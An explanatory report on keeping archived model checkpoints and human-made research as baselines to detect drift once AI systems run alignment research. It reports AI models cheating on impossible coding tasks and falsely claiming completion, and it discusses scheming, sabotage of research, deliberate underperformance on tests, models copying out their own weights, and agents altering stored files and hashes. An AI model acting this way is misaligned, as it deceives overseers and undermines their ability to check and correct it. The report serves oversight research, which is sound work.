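# Archived Models and Human Baselines for Detecting Drift in AI-Run Alignment Research

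## Handing alignment research to AI, and what research drift is

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Researchers train models in different ways and compare how they behave, write tests for dishonesty or sabotage, examine the activity inside neural networks, and judge from all the evidence whether a new model is safe to release. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share of it.

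Handing alignment research to AI makes it harder to tell whether the research is still sound. Suppose that in 2028 AI systems run most alignment research and report that models have become safer. The people who read the report may lack the time or understanding to check it, and the AI systems that could check it for them may come from the same line of models as those that wrote it. One remedy is to keep an archive from before the handover and compare later findings with it. The archive would hold checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) saved at one moment, along with research that people did themselves, the datasets they used and the scores that models of the time achieved. Any of these can serve as a baseline, which is a recorded result, score or model to compare later ones with.

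Deference means relying on AI research or judgment that people can't fully check. Ryan Greenblatt described it in detail in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026). Greenblatt considers AI systems that do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. In full deference, people use and trust the AI for everything, and they would be in trouble if it were seriously misaligned. Both conditions come in degrees. Under partial deference, people might keep some weak safeguards and keep doing the work themselves in certain fields, while relying on AI in fields where checking is hard. They can also defer task by task, which Greenblatt expects to matter well before full deference does.

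Some writers say "hand-off" instead. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses that word only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. On Carlsmith's account, an AI could do alignment research as well as the best human experts while people still evaluated the work and stepped in when they saw a problem. The public figures are about the share of research that AI performs, which is a different quantity from the share that people can no longer check.

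### How far the handover has gone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published unusually detailed figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives a figure of under 1% for February, while the Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and operated with full autonomy in none of it.

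According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned each a level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

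The 26% figure has three limitations. First, it covers AI research and development in general, and alignment research is a small part of that. KSL reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power went to safety work, though the share was 12% within the research that AI itself carried out. These shares probably understate the effort, because safety work often needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Second, the grader is also a Claude model, so the index would rise if a later Claude rated the same work more generously. Third, outsiders can check little of this from public evidence. The evaluation group METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence allowed several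 plausible readings anyway.

OpenAI similarly announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

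### Why there is no single "before"

An archive of work from before the handover needs a cutoff date, and that date depends on the task. AI took over coding early and is taking over the choice of what to do next in a research project later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic also reports that automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments) have already outperformed a group of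 28 experienced people on narrow problems with a clear score. At OpenAI, at least, humans still set the priorities of the whole laboratory.

People hand different kinds of research work to AI at different times, so "pre-deference" can only mean dating from before they handed over a given kind. For example, a person might have chosen the question for a paper in spring 2026 and interpreted the result, while an AI wrote the code. That paper is pre-deference as evidence of how people chose questions, but not as evidence of how they wrote code.

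Even those dates are hard to determine, because a team can use AI without deferring to it. A team that lets an AI write its code and then tests the code thoroughly has deferred very little. Deference begins when the checking stops being adequate, and nobody records when that happens. The safest course is to archive early and to note which parts of each item people did and which AI did.

### Errors without sabotage

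Much of the worry about AI-run alignment research concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a hidden objective and might sabotage the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argues that the research could go wrong without scheming. It could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody has noticed, and so lead a developer to release a misaligned model in good faith. The paper sets aside sabotage and the outcome in which the research finds no solution and everyone knows it.

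In one scenario, Agent N works with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. They produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. A mistake in one assessment can carry over into all the later ones.

The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether it was done correctly. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others people make systematic errors in judgment. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise". Alignment research includes many such tasks because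 nobody can safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests or probes of a model's internal activity, and someone must then judge how much these show about what the AI would do with a real chance to cause harm. An AI that learns to make this judgment from human judgments also learns their flaws.

Individually sound results can also add up to a false or wildly overconfident conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, each with some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each paper's finding is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. A reader who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent multiplies ten factors of two and gets odds of 1,024 to 1 that the agent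 is not scheming. If the ten papers in effect repeat one observation, the correct odds are 2 to 1.

Human research has both faults. The authors give five reasons why the errors should be harder to spot when AI does the work:

- Training on human approval pushes AI research towards whatever reviewers accept, more strongly than anything pushes human researchers. The errors that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss.
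- AI agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so give the test away to the model taking it. A reviewer used to human errors may not think to look.
- Agents share weights, training processes and data, so their errors coincide more than those of separate people.
- Agents produce far more research. An assessment may rest on a body of work so large that nobody can trace how its parts depend on one another.
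- Aligning a system much more capable than people may require arguments that people cannot follow, and then no human reviewer can find the mistake.

Current models certainly misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from earlier in 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. But those were coding tasks, and the developers caught the misbehavior. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that models make errors nobody catches. Such errors have not been counted and hardly could be, so the claim rests on reasoning about what training rewards. That reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

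An obvious reply is that science has always contained undetected errors and has eventually corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiment and then special relativity forced them to give it up. The authors accept this history but doubt that it carries over to alignment research, since a developer who trusts an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith is more hopeful, arguing that much alignment research is empirical and resembles ordinary science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. In Carlsmith's plan, automated researchers could do much of this empirical work first, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research, which people can assess by little other than thinking it through. The disagreement is about how cleanly the empirical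 work can be separated from the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red teaming, in which an AI attacks a model to expose its faults, involves many small decisions about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. If so, people can reliably evaluate less of the early work than Carlsmith's plan requires.

For an archive, the reason about shared weights and data matters most. When one AI checks another's research and the two have a common origin, the check is worth less than it appears to be. Research that people did before the handover has mistakes of its own, but they come from a different source. (Whether agreement with that older work shows that a new finding is correct is another matter.)

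### Research drift and its possible causes

Research drift happens when the aims, standards or conclusions of research change gradually, without anyone noticing and without better evidence to justify the change. Aims can drift through the choice of what to measure. Human researchers currently devise most of the metrics that AI agents optimise for, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to devise their own in time. A flaw in such a metric would then affect all the research that optimises for it. Standards drift if reviewers accept experiments with slightly weaker controls each year. Conclusions drift if reviewers become slightly more confident with each successive safety assessment, even though the evidence is the same.

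The clause about evidence excludes ordinary progress from the definition. Physicists had good reason to abandon the aether, so that change in what their field accepted was not drift. Sabotage could cause drift but isn't necessary for it, and purely human fields drift too. Long stretches of AI work may give drift more opportunity to develop. Redwood Research lists robustness to "memetic drift", roughly a shift in the ideas that AIs pick up and pass on as they work, as one requirement for deferring to AIs, because they would have to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human labour.

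An observer sees only that results have changed. Suppose a human team finds deceptive answers in 12% of its trials of a model in 2025, and an AI researcher reports 4% for a current model in 2027. The systems under study may have changed, if models have become more honest. The researcher may have changed, if the AI drops ambiguous trials that the human team would have counted. The judges may have changed, if whoever decides what counts as deceptive has become more lenient. The test may also have changed, if somebody updated the prompts or scoring code, or if the questions ended up in the new model's training data.

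A little notation shows what it takes to pull these apart. Write the result as Y(R, J, T, S), for researcher, judges, test and systems, with 0 for the old version of each and 1 for the new. The observed change is then the sum of four steps:

Y(1,1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0,0) =

- [Y(1,0,0,0) − Y(0,0,0,0)], the effect of the new researcher
- plus [Y(1,1,0,0) − Y(1,0,0,0)], the effect of the new judges
- plus [Y(1,1,1,0) − Y(1,1,0,0)], the effect of the new test
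- plus [Y(1,1,1,1) − Y(1,1,1,0)], the effect of the new systems

The middle terms cancel, so the sum is exact. But we normally observe only two of the five quantities, the all-old result and the all-new one. The other three mix old and new. For instance, Y(1,0,0,0) is what the new researcher would find when studying the old models with the old test and the old judges. Nobody can measure it unless someone has kept all three, or good substitutes for them.

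The terms of the split can depend on the order in which one swaps old for new, and no archive fixes this. If the new judges are lenient only towards the new researcher's writing style, the effect comes from the combination of the two, so attributing it to either one alone is arbitrary.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) gives a small example of how even one fixed reference can reveal drift. People rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves. Between the waves, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to match the first wave's ratings, hoping to get better ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. But the raters had also scored one unchanged human-written idea in both waves, and its rating rose by 0.44 points, which can only have come from a change in the judging. Subtracting that rise turns the apparent gain into a loss of 0.15. The loss may not be real, because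 the correction relies on a single idea and assumes that the raters' standards moved equally for human and AI ideas. Even so, the raw scores can no longer support the claim that the ideas improved, and without the repeated idea nobody would have had reason to doubt it.

### What anyone has kept so far

A brief search in December 2026 found no published plan from any laboratory or institute to archive a pre-handover record for detecting research drift. The search did not individually check the publications of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI institutes, so such a plan may exist. Companies may also hold suitable records that they have not disclosed.

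The closest existing practice is Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will also preserve a report that includes an interview with the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi wrote that he had seen no other AI lab go as far, and that practical access to the old models still had to be worked out.

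Anthropic made the promise for reasons other than detecting research drift. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the policy, lists the safety risk from models that act to avoid being shut down, the possible welfare of the models, and the wish to keep options open. Anthropic does count limits on research among the downsides of retiring a model, which is close to the purpose here. But the promise covers only weights and retirement reports, not human-written research, the datasets and scoring code behind old results, or the verdicts of the people who judged those results. So on its own, it would mostly help with the part of a change that comes from the models.

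The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has begun to track its own automated research runs and analyse the logs to classify how such research fails, as *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes. Those logs will be useful for comparing one AI researcher with the next, but they start after the handover to AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose, as future work, taking the notes, code and intermediate documents of completed research projects and measuring how well an agent continues them compared with what the human researchers did. They intend this as a test of ability, but the same material would also make a baseline for drift if someone collected it now and labelled it by who did what.

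## Archiving a model so that it can be run again years later

Running an old model requires more than the file that contains its weights. Other software has to turn a question into numbers, do the arithmetic and turn the result back into text. If any of this software has changed, the model may behave differently than it originally did, and researchers who compare it with a newer AI could mistake the difference for drift.

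### What to store besides the weights

Language models read and write tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, and a tokenizer converts between text and tokens. The wrong tokenizer usually produces gibberish, which people will notice, but smaller mismatches are harder to spot. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on five inference engines, the programs that run trained models. It kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and compared the results with those of a standard reference program. One engine, Ollama, added an extra start-of-text token even when set to pass prompts through unchanged. Removing that token raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.34 percentage points. With the extra token, the model still solved about three quarters of the problems,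 so it wouldn't have looked broken.

The archive also needs the sampling settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Ollama penalises repetition by default. When Pape and colleagues switched the penalty off, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, gained 11.67 points on GSM8K. Outside researchers can't always restore old settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its programming interface (API) no longer accepts temperature, top-p or top-k, three settings that control how random a model's output is.

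A system prompt is text that the developer puts in front of every conversation. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that most chat products use one that the public can't see. Even small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour considerably. Many products also filter the output or let the model search the web. Anyone who revives the weights without these additions is studying something different from what people used at the time. An archive should therefore let researchers run the model both with and without them.

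AI agents that do research also depend on tools, such as a command line or a search engine. Without its old tools, an agent will fail at tasks it used to complete and will look less capable than it was. Tools can disappear along with the model. When OpenAI retired its coding model codex-mini-latest in February 2026, it also dropped the command-line tool that worked only with that model, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The company also scheduled its platform for running tests and its feature for storing prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026. Teams that had kept their tests only on that platform had to move them or lose them. Web search is harder to preserve, because nobody can store the whole web as it was in 2025. An archive can keep the pages an agent retrieved, but these are of little help if the revived agent searches for something else.

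The inference engine may not last. Of the 200 engines Pape and colleagues counted in January 2026, 44 had received no updates to their main code for six months. An archive can store the exact version of the engine in a container, a package that includes the other software a program needs. The container still needs a compatible chip and driver, so it would be sensible to add a simple, slow version of the inference code that runs on an ordinary processor.

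The remaining items come from the model's training. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and behave well. Researchers need the base model to tell which habits came from the later training, intermediate checkpoints to tell when a habit appeared, and the training data to check whether the model had already seen the questions in a test. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that weights alone are only sometimes enough for studying a model's internal mechanisms, and that such work may also need the training data or training code.

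Researchers have often failed to record these details. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers ran language models on their own machines. Of the 2,257 papers that offered no code, only 36% named the inference engine. Of the 5,638 code repositories that the team could inspect, 1,778 didn't list their software dependencies. Much of the human-led research that would be useful as a baseline may therefore already be difficult to rerun exactly.

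### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even a complete archive won't reproduce every old answer word for word. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027.

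Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examined, "know" was more probable than "have", at 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can alter the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and number of prompts processed at once. The models always chose the most probable token, which should remove all randomness. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. In FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, it was zero. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score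 a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

Answers can vary even on a single machine. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The company Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers (summarised in Willison, 2025). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt in the company's experiment produced 80 different outputs. Engineers can fix this with software that does the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that, in 50 trials, one engine gave up to 18 different outputs in its normal mode and only one in its deterministic mode. But the outputs are guaranteed to match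 only while the software and the chip stay the same, and archivists can't count on that for long.

To detect drift, a rerun usually only needs to reproduce the original averages and conclusions. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran one small model on two different graphics chips and found that the tokens differed in about 58% of calls. But accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration, and none of the nine rechecked conclusions was reversed. This is encouraging, although the two chips had the same architecture and a chip from 2031 may differ much more.

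Software changes look more dangerous. In the comparison by Pape and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 16.6 points higher on GSM8K with the best engine than with the worst. Much of that gap came from hidden defaults that an archivist could record and correct. But the choice of engine also changed the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on the same model by 8.9 points. A change of engine could conceivably account for the whole difference in the invented example, where deceptive answers fell from 12% to 4%. Researchers therefore need to know how much a result varies between faithful revivals before they attribute a change to drift.

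### Checking a revived model

A cryptographic hash can show that the file of weights is intact. It is a short string calculated from the file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. An archivist records the hash when storing the weights and calculates it again before running the model years later. If the two strings match, the file has not decayed or been altered, provided that the hash function is still secure and the recorded hash is genuine. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes an interface that displays the hash of the model file in use, while separate logs record the versions of the software, chip and driver.

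The archive also needs reference outputs, because a matching hash doesn't show that the software around the weights works properly. These are prompts and answers recorded while the model was in normal use, with some of the model's intermediate calculations. *MemVanta* (2026) recommends comparing a model's internal activations and its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, with those from a trusted program. Small deviations are normal, but large ones can point to faults such as a mismatched tokenizer.

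Karvonen and colleagues developed a more exact test for customers who want to check that a provider is really running the model it advertises. Let ℓᵢ be the logit of token i, T the temperature, and gᵢ a random number fixed by a known seed. The software picks the token with the highest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The checker feeds the provider's finished text into a trusted copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token v that copy would have picked. If the provider's text has token t there, the discrepancy is

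δ = z_v − z_t

δ is zero when the trusted copy and the provider agree on a token, and it grows as the copy's preference for its own token gets stronger. Because the copy follows the provider's text instead of writing its own, one early difference can't make all the later tokens differ. The checker then averages δ over many tokens. In the experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect weights compressed to 4 bits. A variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens.

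An archive could use the same calculation in reverse, treating stored text from the original model as trusted and testing the revived model against it. It would also have to store the random seeds and the exact sampling method. The test is weaker when the hardware differs. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs of one larger model on two types of chip, the average discrepancy no longer revealed an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Archivists could record reference outputs on several machines to learn how much harmless variation to expect, although future chips may go beyond that range.

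These checks are worth the trouble because errors in running a model are easy to miss. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks, even though paying customers were using the service all the time. An archived model that a few researchers start up once a year would get far less scrutiny.

### What developers keep, and what outsiders lose

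On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve model weights, including those of models in significant internal use. Including these models matters because one that does alignment research inside a company may never be released to the public. But Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains no promise to keep base models, intermediate checkpoints, training data or old software. One reason Anthropic gave for the policy was the loss to users who value a particular model. It still retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number.

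In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 3, though retired, would remain available to all paying users of its chat site and, on request, through the API. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every later model. It has since withdrawn Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from its API, and on November 30, 2026, it withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 14 months old.

Under its published rules, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model from its API, and it may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity afterwards. It shut down versions of GPT-4 and o1 in October 2026 and plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11. Whether it keeps the weights is unclear. In a forum post, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked whether GPT-4o would go into cold storage or be deleted. For Google, the best available evidence is Zvi's remark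 in November 2025 that no other lab had gone as far as Anthropic, but this remark was not a systematic survey.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI published weights in August 2025 for the first time since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Anthropic had released no open-weight models by July 2026 (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copies where the licence allows, since a publisher can change or remove the files. These copies give outsiders a dependable baseline, but not for the closed models to which Anthropic is handing its research.

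When a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside can repeat earlier experiments on it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, performance on this test shifted by as much as 60%. Both GPT-3.5 versions tested are gone, so outside researchers can no longer investigate what changed between them. Even while a closed model is available, outsiders mostly see only its text, so they can save its answers, but only the company can record the activations that would make a later revival easy to check.

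### Why a dated series is better than one clean copy

An archived model may be a product of AI work. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, for example, learned to reason from text written by a larger model, DeepSeek R1. Developers also take much of their training data from the web, where AI-written text is common. Since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026, a Claude checkpoint from that month probably depends on AI-written code even if people selected all of its data. If the old and new models inherited a flaw from the same source, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the flaw. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is, so the case for precautions is theoretical.

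Keeping only the oldest model would not solve the problem. GPT-2 predates nearly all AI-written text on the web, but it can't do alignment research, so comparing it with a 2028 model would mix up differences in ability with differences in standards. A later checkpoint is more capable, but more AI work is likely to have gone into it.

A dated series makes this trade-off less severe. Suppose a developer keeps one checkpoint per quarter from 2023 to 2026, for a total of 16, and finds that an AI researcher in 2028 accepts a kind of weak evidence that the first checkpoint rejects. If the change happened once and then persisted, the developer can test a checkpoint in the middle of the series, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Four tests are enough to find which two neighbouring models the change happened between, and the developer can then look at what changed in the training.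 A sudden shift just after the developer first used training data from another model would suggest inheritance, while a gradual shift would fit growing ability better, though neither pattern would be proof.

Each checkpoint needs a record of which models wrote or filtered its training text, which models graded its answers, and how much of its training code AI wrote. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which checkpoint is clean, and it may be impossible to know. But comparing a series of checkpoints can't reveal a flaw that was there from the start.

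### The security objection

Keeping old models is also risky. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that researchers lose something when a model disappears but argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model might deliberately perform badly on them. Häggström imagines a company discovering, well after release, that its model is extremely good at making biological weapons. If the company keeps the weights, somebody could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them to an outside computer. If the danger were severe enough, keeping them would be reckless. Häggström thinks this scenario is plausible enough that no company should commit in advance to keeping weights.

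One reader of the essay replied that the company could move such a model to a maximum-security site with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and perhaps set a date for deleting it. *Model weight preservation* finds the objection fairly compelling. It acknowledges that an unconditional promise might help people make deals with misaligned AIs, but doubts that such a promise would be credible. It prefers a promise with exceptions for safety.

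An archive for detecting drift could accept most of these restrictions. Researchers would run the old models only occasionally, so they could keep them on a disconnected machine. This would prevent theft over the network, but an employee could still walk out with a copy. A deletion date would do more harm, because the archive becomes useful only after years have passed. If a developer has to destroy a model, it can first record the model's answers to a large and varied set of research questions. Later researchers could use those answers as a baseline, but they couldn't ask the model anything new.

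### Cost, custody and access

Storage is cheap. *Model weight preservation* cites estimates from three chatbots that keeping one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost less than $100 a year. Chatbots are a poor source for this, but simple arithmetic also suggests that the cost is small. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so a hundred such checkpoints would take up 200. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, would add another 40, and a company that trains frontier models can easily afford to store the resulting 240 terabytes.

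Running old models for the public costs much more than running them for research. As Zvi explains, engineers have to keep each one compatible with current systems, and the company must either hold computers ready for it or start it up on request, which is slow and expensive. A commenter on Zvi's post argued that running an old model once a month would need very little computing power, unless its software was difficult to reinstall. Maintaining that software is likely to be a research archive's main expense.

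Anthropic's promise ends if the company does, so Zvi suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case and hold them until it is safe to release them. An outside custodian would be useful even while the company survives. If AI agents maintain the company's storage, they also maintain the record that people would use to check the agents' research. A mistake or sabotage could then change both a file and the hash stored beside it. An offline second copy would protect against this, especially if an independent body kept the hash. That body could also hold an encrypted copy of the weights, which it couldn't run because the company would keep the key.

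Outside researchers would still need a way to run experiments. Anthropic says it intends to grant API access to Claude Opus 3 liberally, which would let them put new questions to an old model. But the API would return only text, so they couldn't compare the model's activations with a stored reference. To confirm that the model has been revived correctly, they would need Anthropic to run that check or let them run it on its machines.

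## Measuring how far a new AI researcher has moved from a frozen one

Once a developer has revived an old AI researcher, it can give the old model and a new one the same work and compare their answers. For example, both could read 1,000 accounts of past experiments and judge whether the evidence in each supports its conclusion. If everything else is held the same, the difference in their scores is due to the change of model. The natural choice of old model is the one that the new model replaces, but that comparison can miss a slow decline.

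### Why to compare with both the predecessor and the original

Suppose a model gets 90% of the 1,000 items right. Its score would vary a little by chance if the developer drew another 1,000 items of the same kind. For two equally good models, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points.

When only chance separates two scores, they differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, in 95% of cases, so a developer would dismiss a one-point fall as noise. Suppose each of ten successive models scores one point lower than the one before. Each passes a comparison with its predecessor, but the tenth scores 80%, which is ten points and more than six standard errors below the original. If the developer had compared every model with the original, it would have noticed the decline at the third successor, which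 scores 87%.

Better statistics help only somewhat. If both models answer the same items, the developer can ignore those on which they agree. Suppose a successor fails 30 items that its predecessor got right and gets 20 right that its predecessor failed. Using only these 50 items shrinks the margin of noise to about 1.4 points, which is still too wide to detect a one-point fall. Using about 7,000 items would reduce the margin to one point even without this pairing, but each in a series of half-point falls would still go undetected.

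Comparing only with the original has the opposite weakness, because a change can appear and then disappear. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 3 worked on a file, it kept all the doctests, which are small tests inside the documentation of Python code. Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. Comparing Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 3 would show no change. If Haiku 3.5 had been writing research code in the meantime, that code would have lost its tests, and nobody would know which results to recheck.

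Making both comparisons produces more false alarms. Ten successors require 19 comparisons, and at the 95% level about one of them will raise an alarm by chance. The developer can check an alarm by repeating the comparison on new items.

### How far twelve open models moved

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how much real models change from one generation to the next. They tested three successive generations of each of four open chat model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All twelve checkpoints answered the same 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks that cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and when to refuse a request. The team worded each question three ways and averaged the results.

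Even identical models would have scored slightly differently, so the team simulated scores without drift. For each line, benchmark and wording, they pooled the answers of the three generations, assumed that all three had the same chance of being right, and drew random scores 5,000 times. In these simulations, neighbouring generations differed by 2.22 points on average. The real models differed by 8.00 points, 3.6 times as much. The result did not depend on any one benchmark or line, since leaving out any one of them kept the average between 6.36 and 9.43 points. It was also not mainly due to models getting bigger, because the average was still 7.68 points where the size stayed the same. Almost half of the changes were drops in score.

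Fan and colleagues compared only neighbouring generations, but their published scores also allow a comparison of the third generation with the first. The average difference is 10.8 points. It would have been 16 if scores had always kept moving in the same direction, but they reversed in 11 of the 20 combinations of model line and benchmark. Qwen's scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were 40.7, 65.0 and 43.0, so comparing only the third model with the first would show a change of 2.3 points and miss two moves of more than 20. Comparing a model only with its predecessor can also hide change. Gemma's truthfulness scores fell from 44.8 to 35.2 to 29.7, and the last two scores show only 5.5 points of that 15.1-point fall.

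The 8-point figure probably doesn't apply to AI researchers. The largest model had only 12 billion weights, the team ran every model in a compressed 4-bit form, and the questions test chat behaviour instead of research judgment. Four of the five benchmarks were also altered versions of the originals. The simulation treats scores as independent although they share questions and models, so the ratio of 3.6 is a rough measure of size and not a significance test. An archive should keep every answer, because this team saved only the number of correct ones and nobody can now compare the models item by item.

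### Drift as distance from the starting point

A score shows only whether answers got better or worse. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, describe a way to measure how much the answers themselves have changed while an AI repeatedly improves its own work. They measure from the initial model, because the changes from one cycle to the next are noisy and could hide slow movement in one direction. Their Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum:

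GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

- The semantic part is the distance in meaning between the old and new answers. A model turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the distance is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two lists.
- The lexical part measures how much the choice of words has changed, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two word distributions.
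- The structural part compares features such as length, number of lines and the presence of code.
- The distributional part compares a collection of recent answers with a collection of early ones, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one collection into the other.

Before the main experiment, people labelled which answers in a small sample had drifted. The team chose the drift index's weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to match those labels. The system then worked on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles each. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index stayed below the threshold in all three areas, at 0.320, 0.330 and 0.354. It rose at first, then levelled off between the third and fifth cycles.

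These results are weaker evidence than they look. Each "improved model" was the same Qwen3-8B with a new prompt, so the experiment shows only how answers change under revision, not the effects of training. The experiment had no comparison run without monitoring, so it's unclear whether monitoring prevented any drift. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the last cycle, 91.5% and 27.5%.

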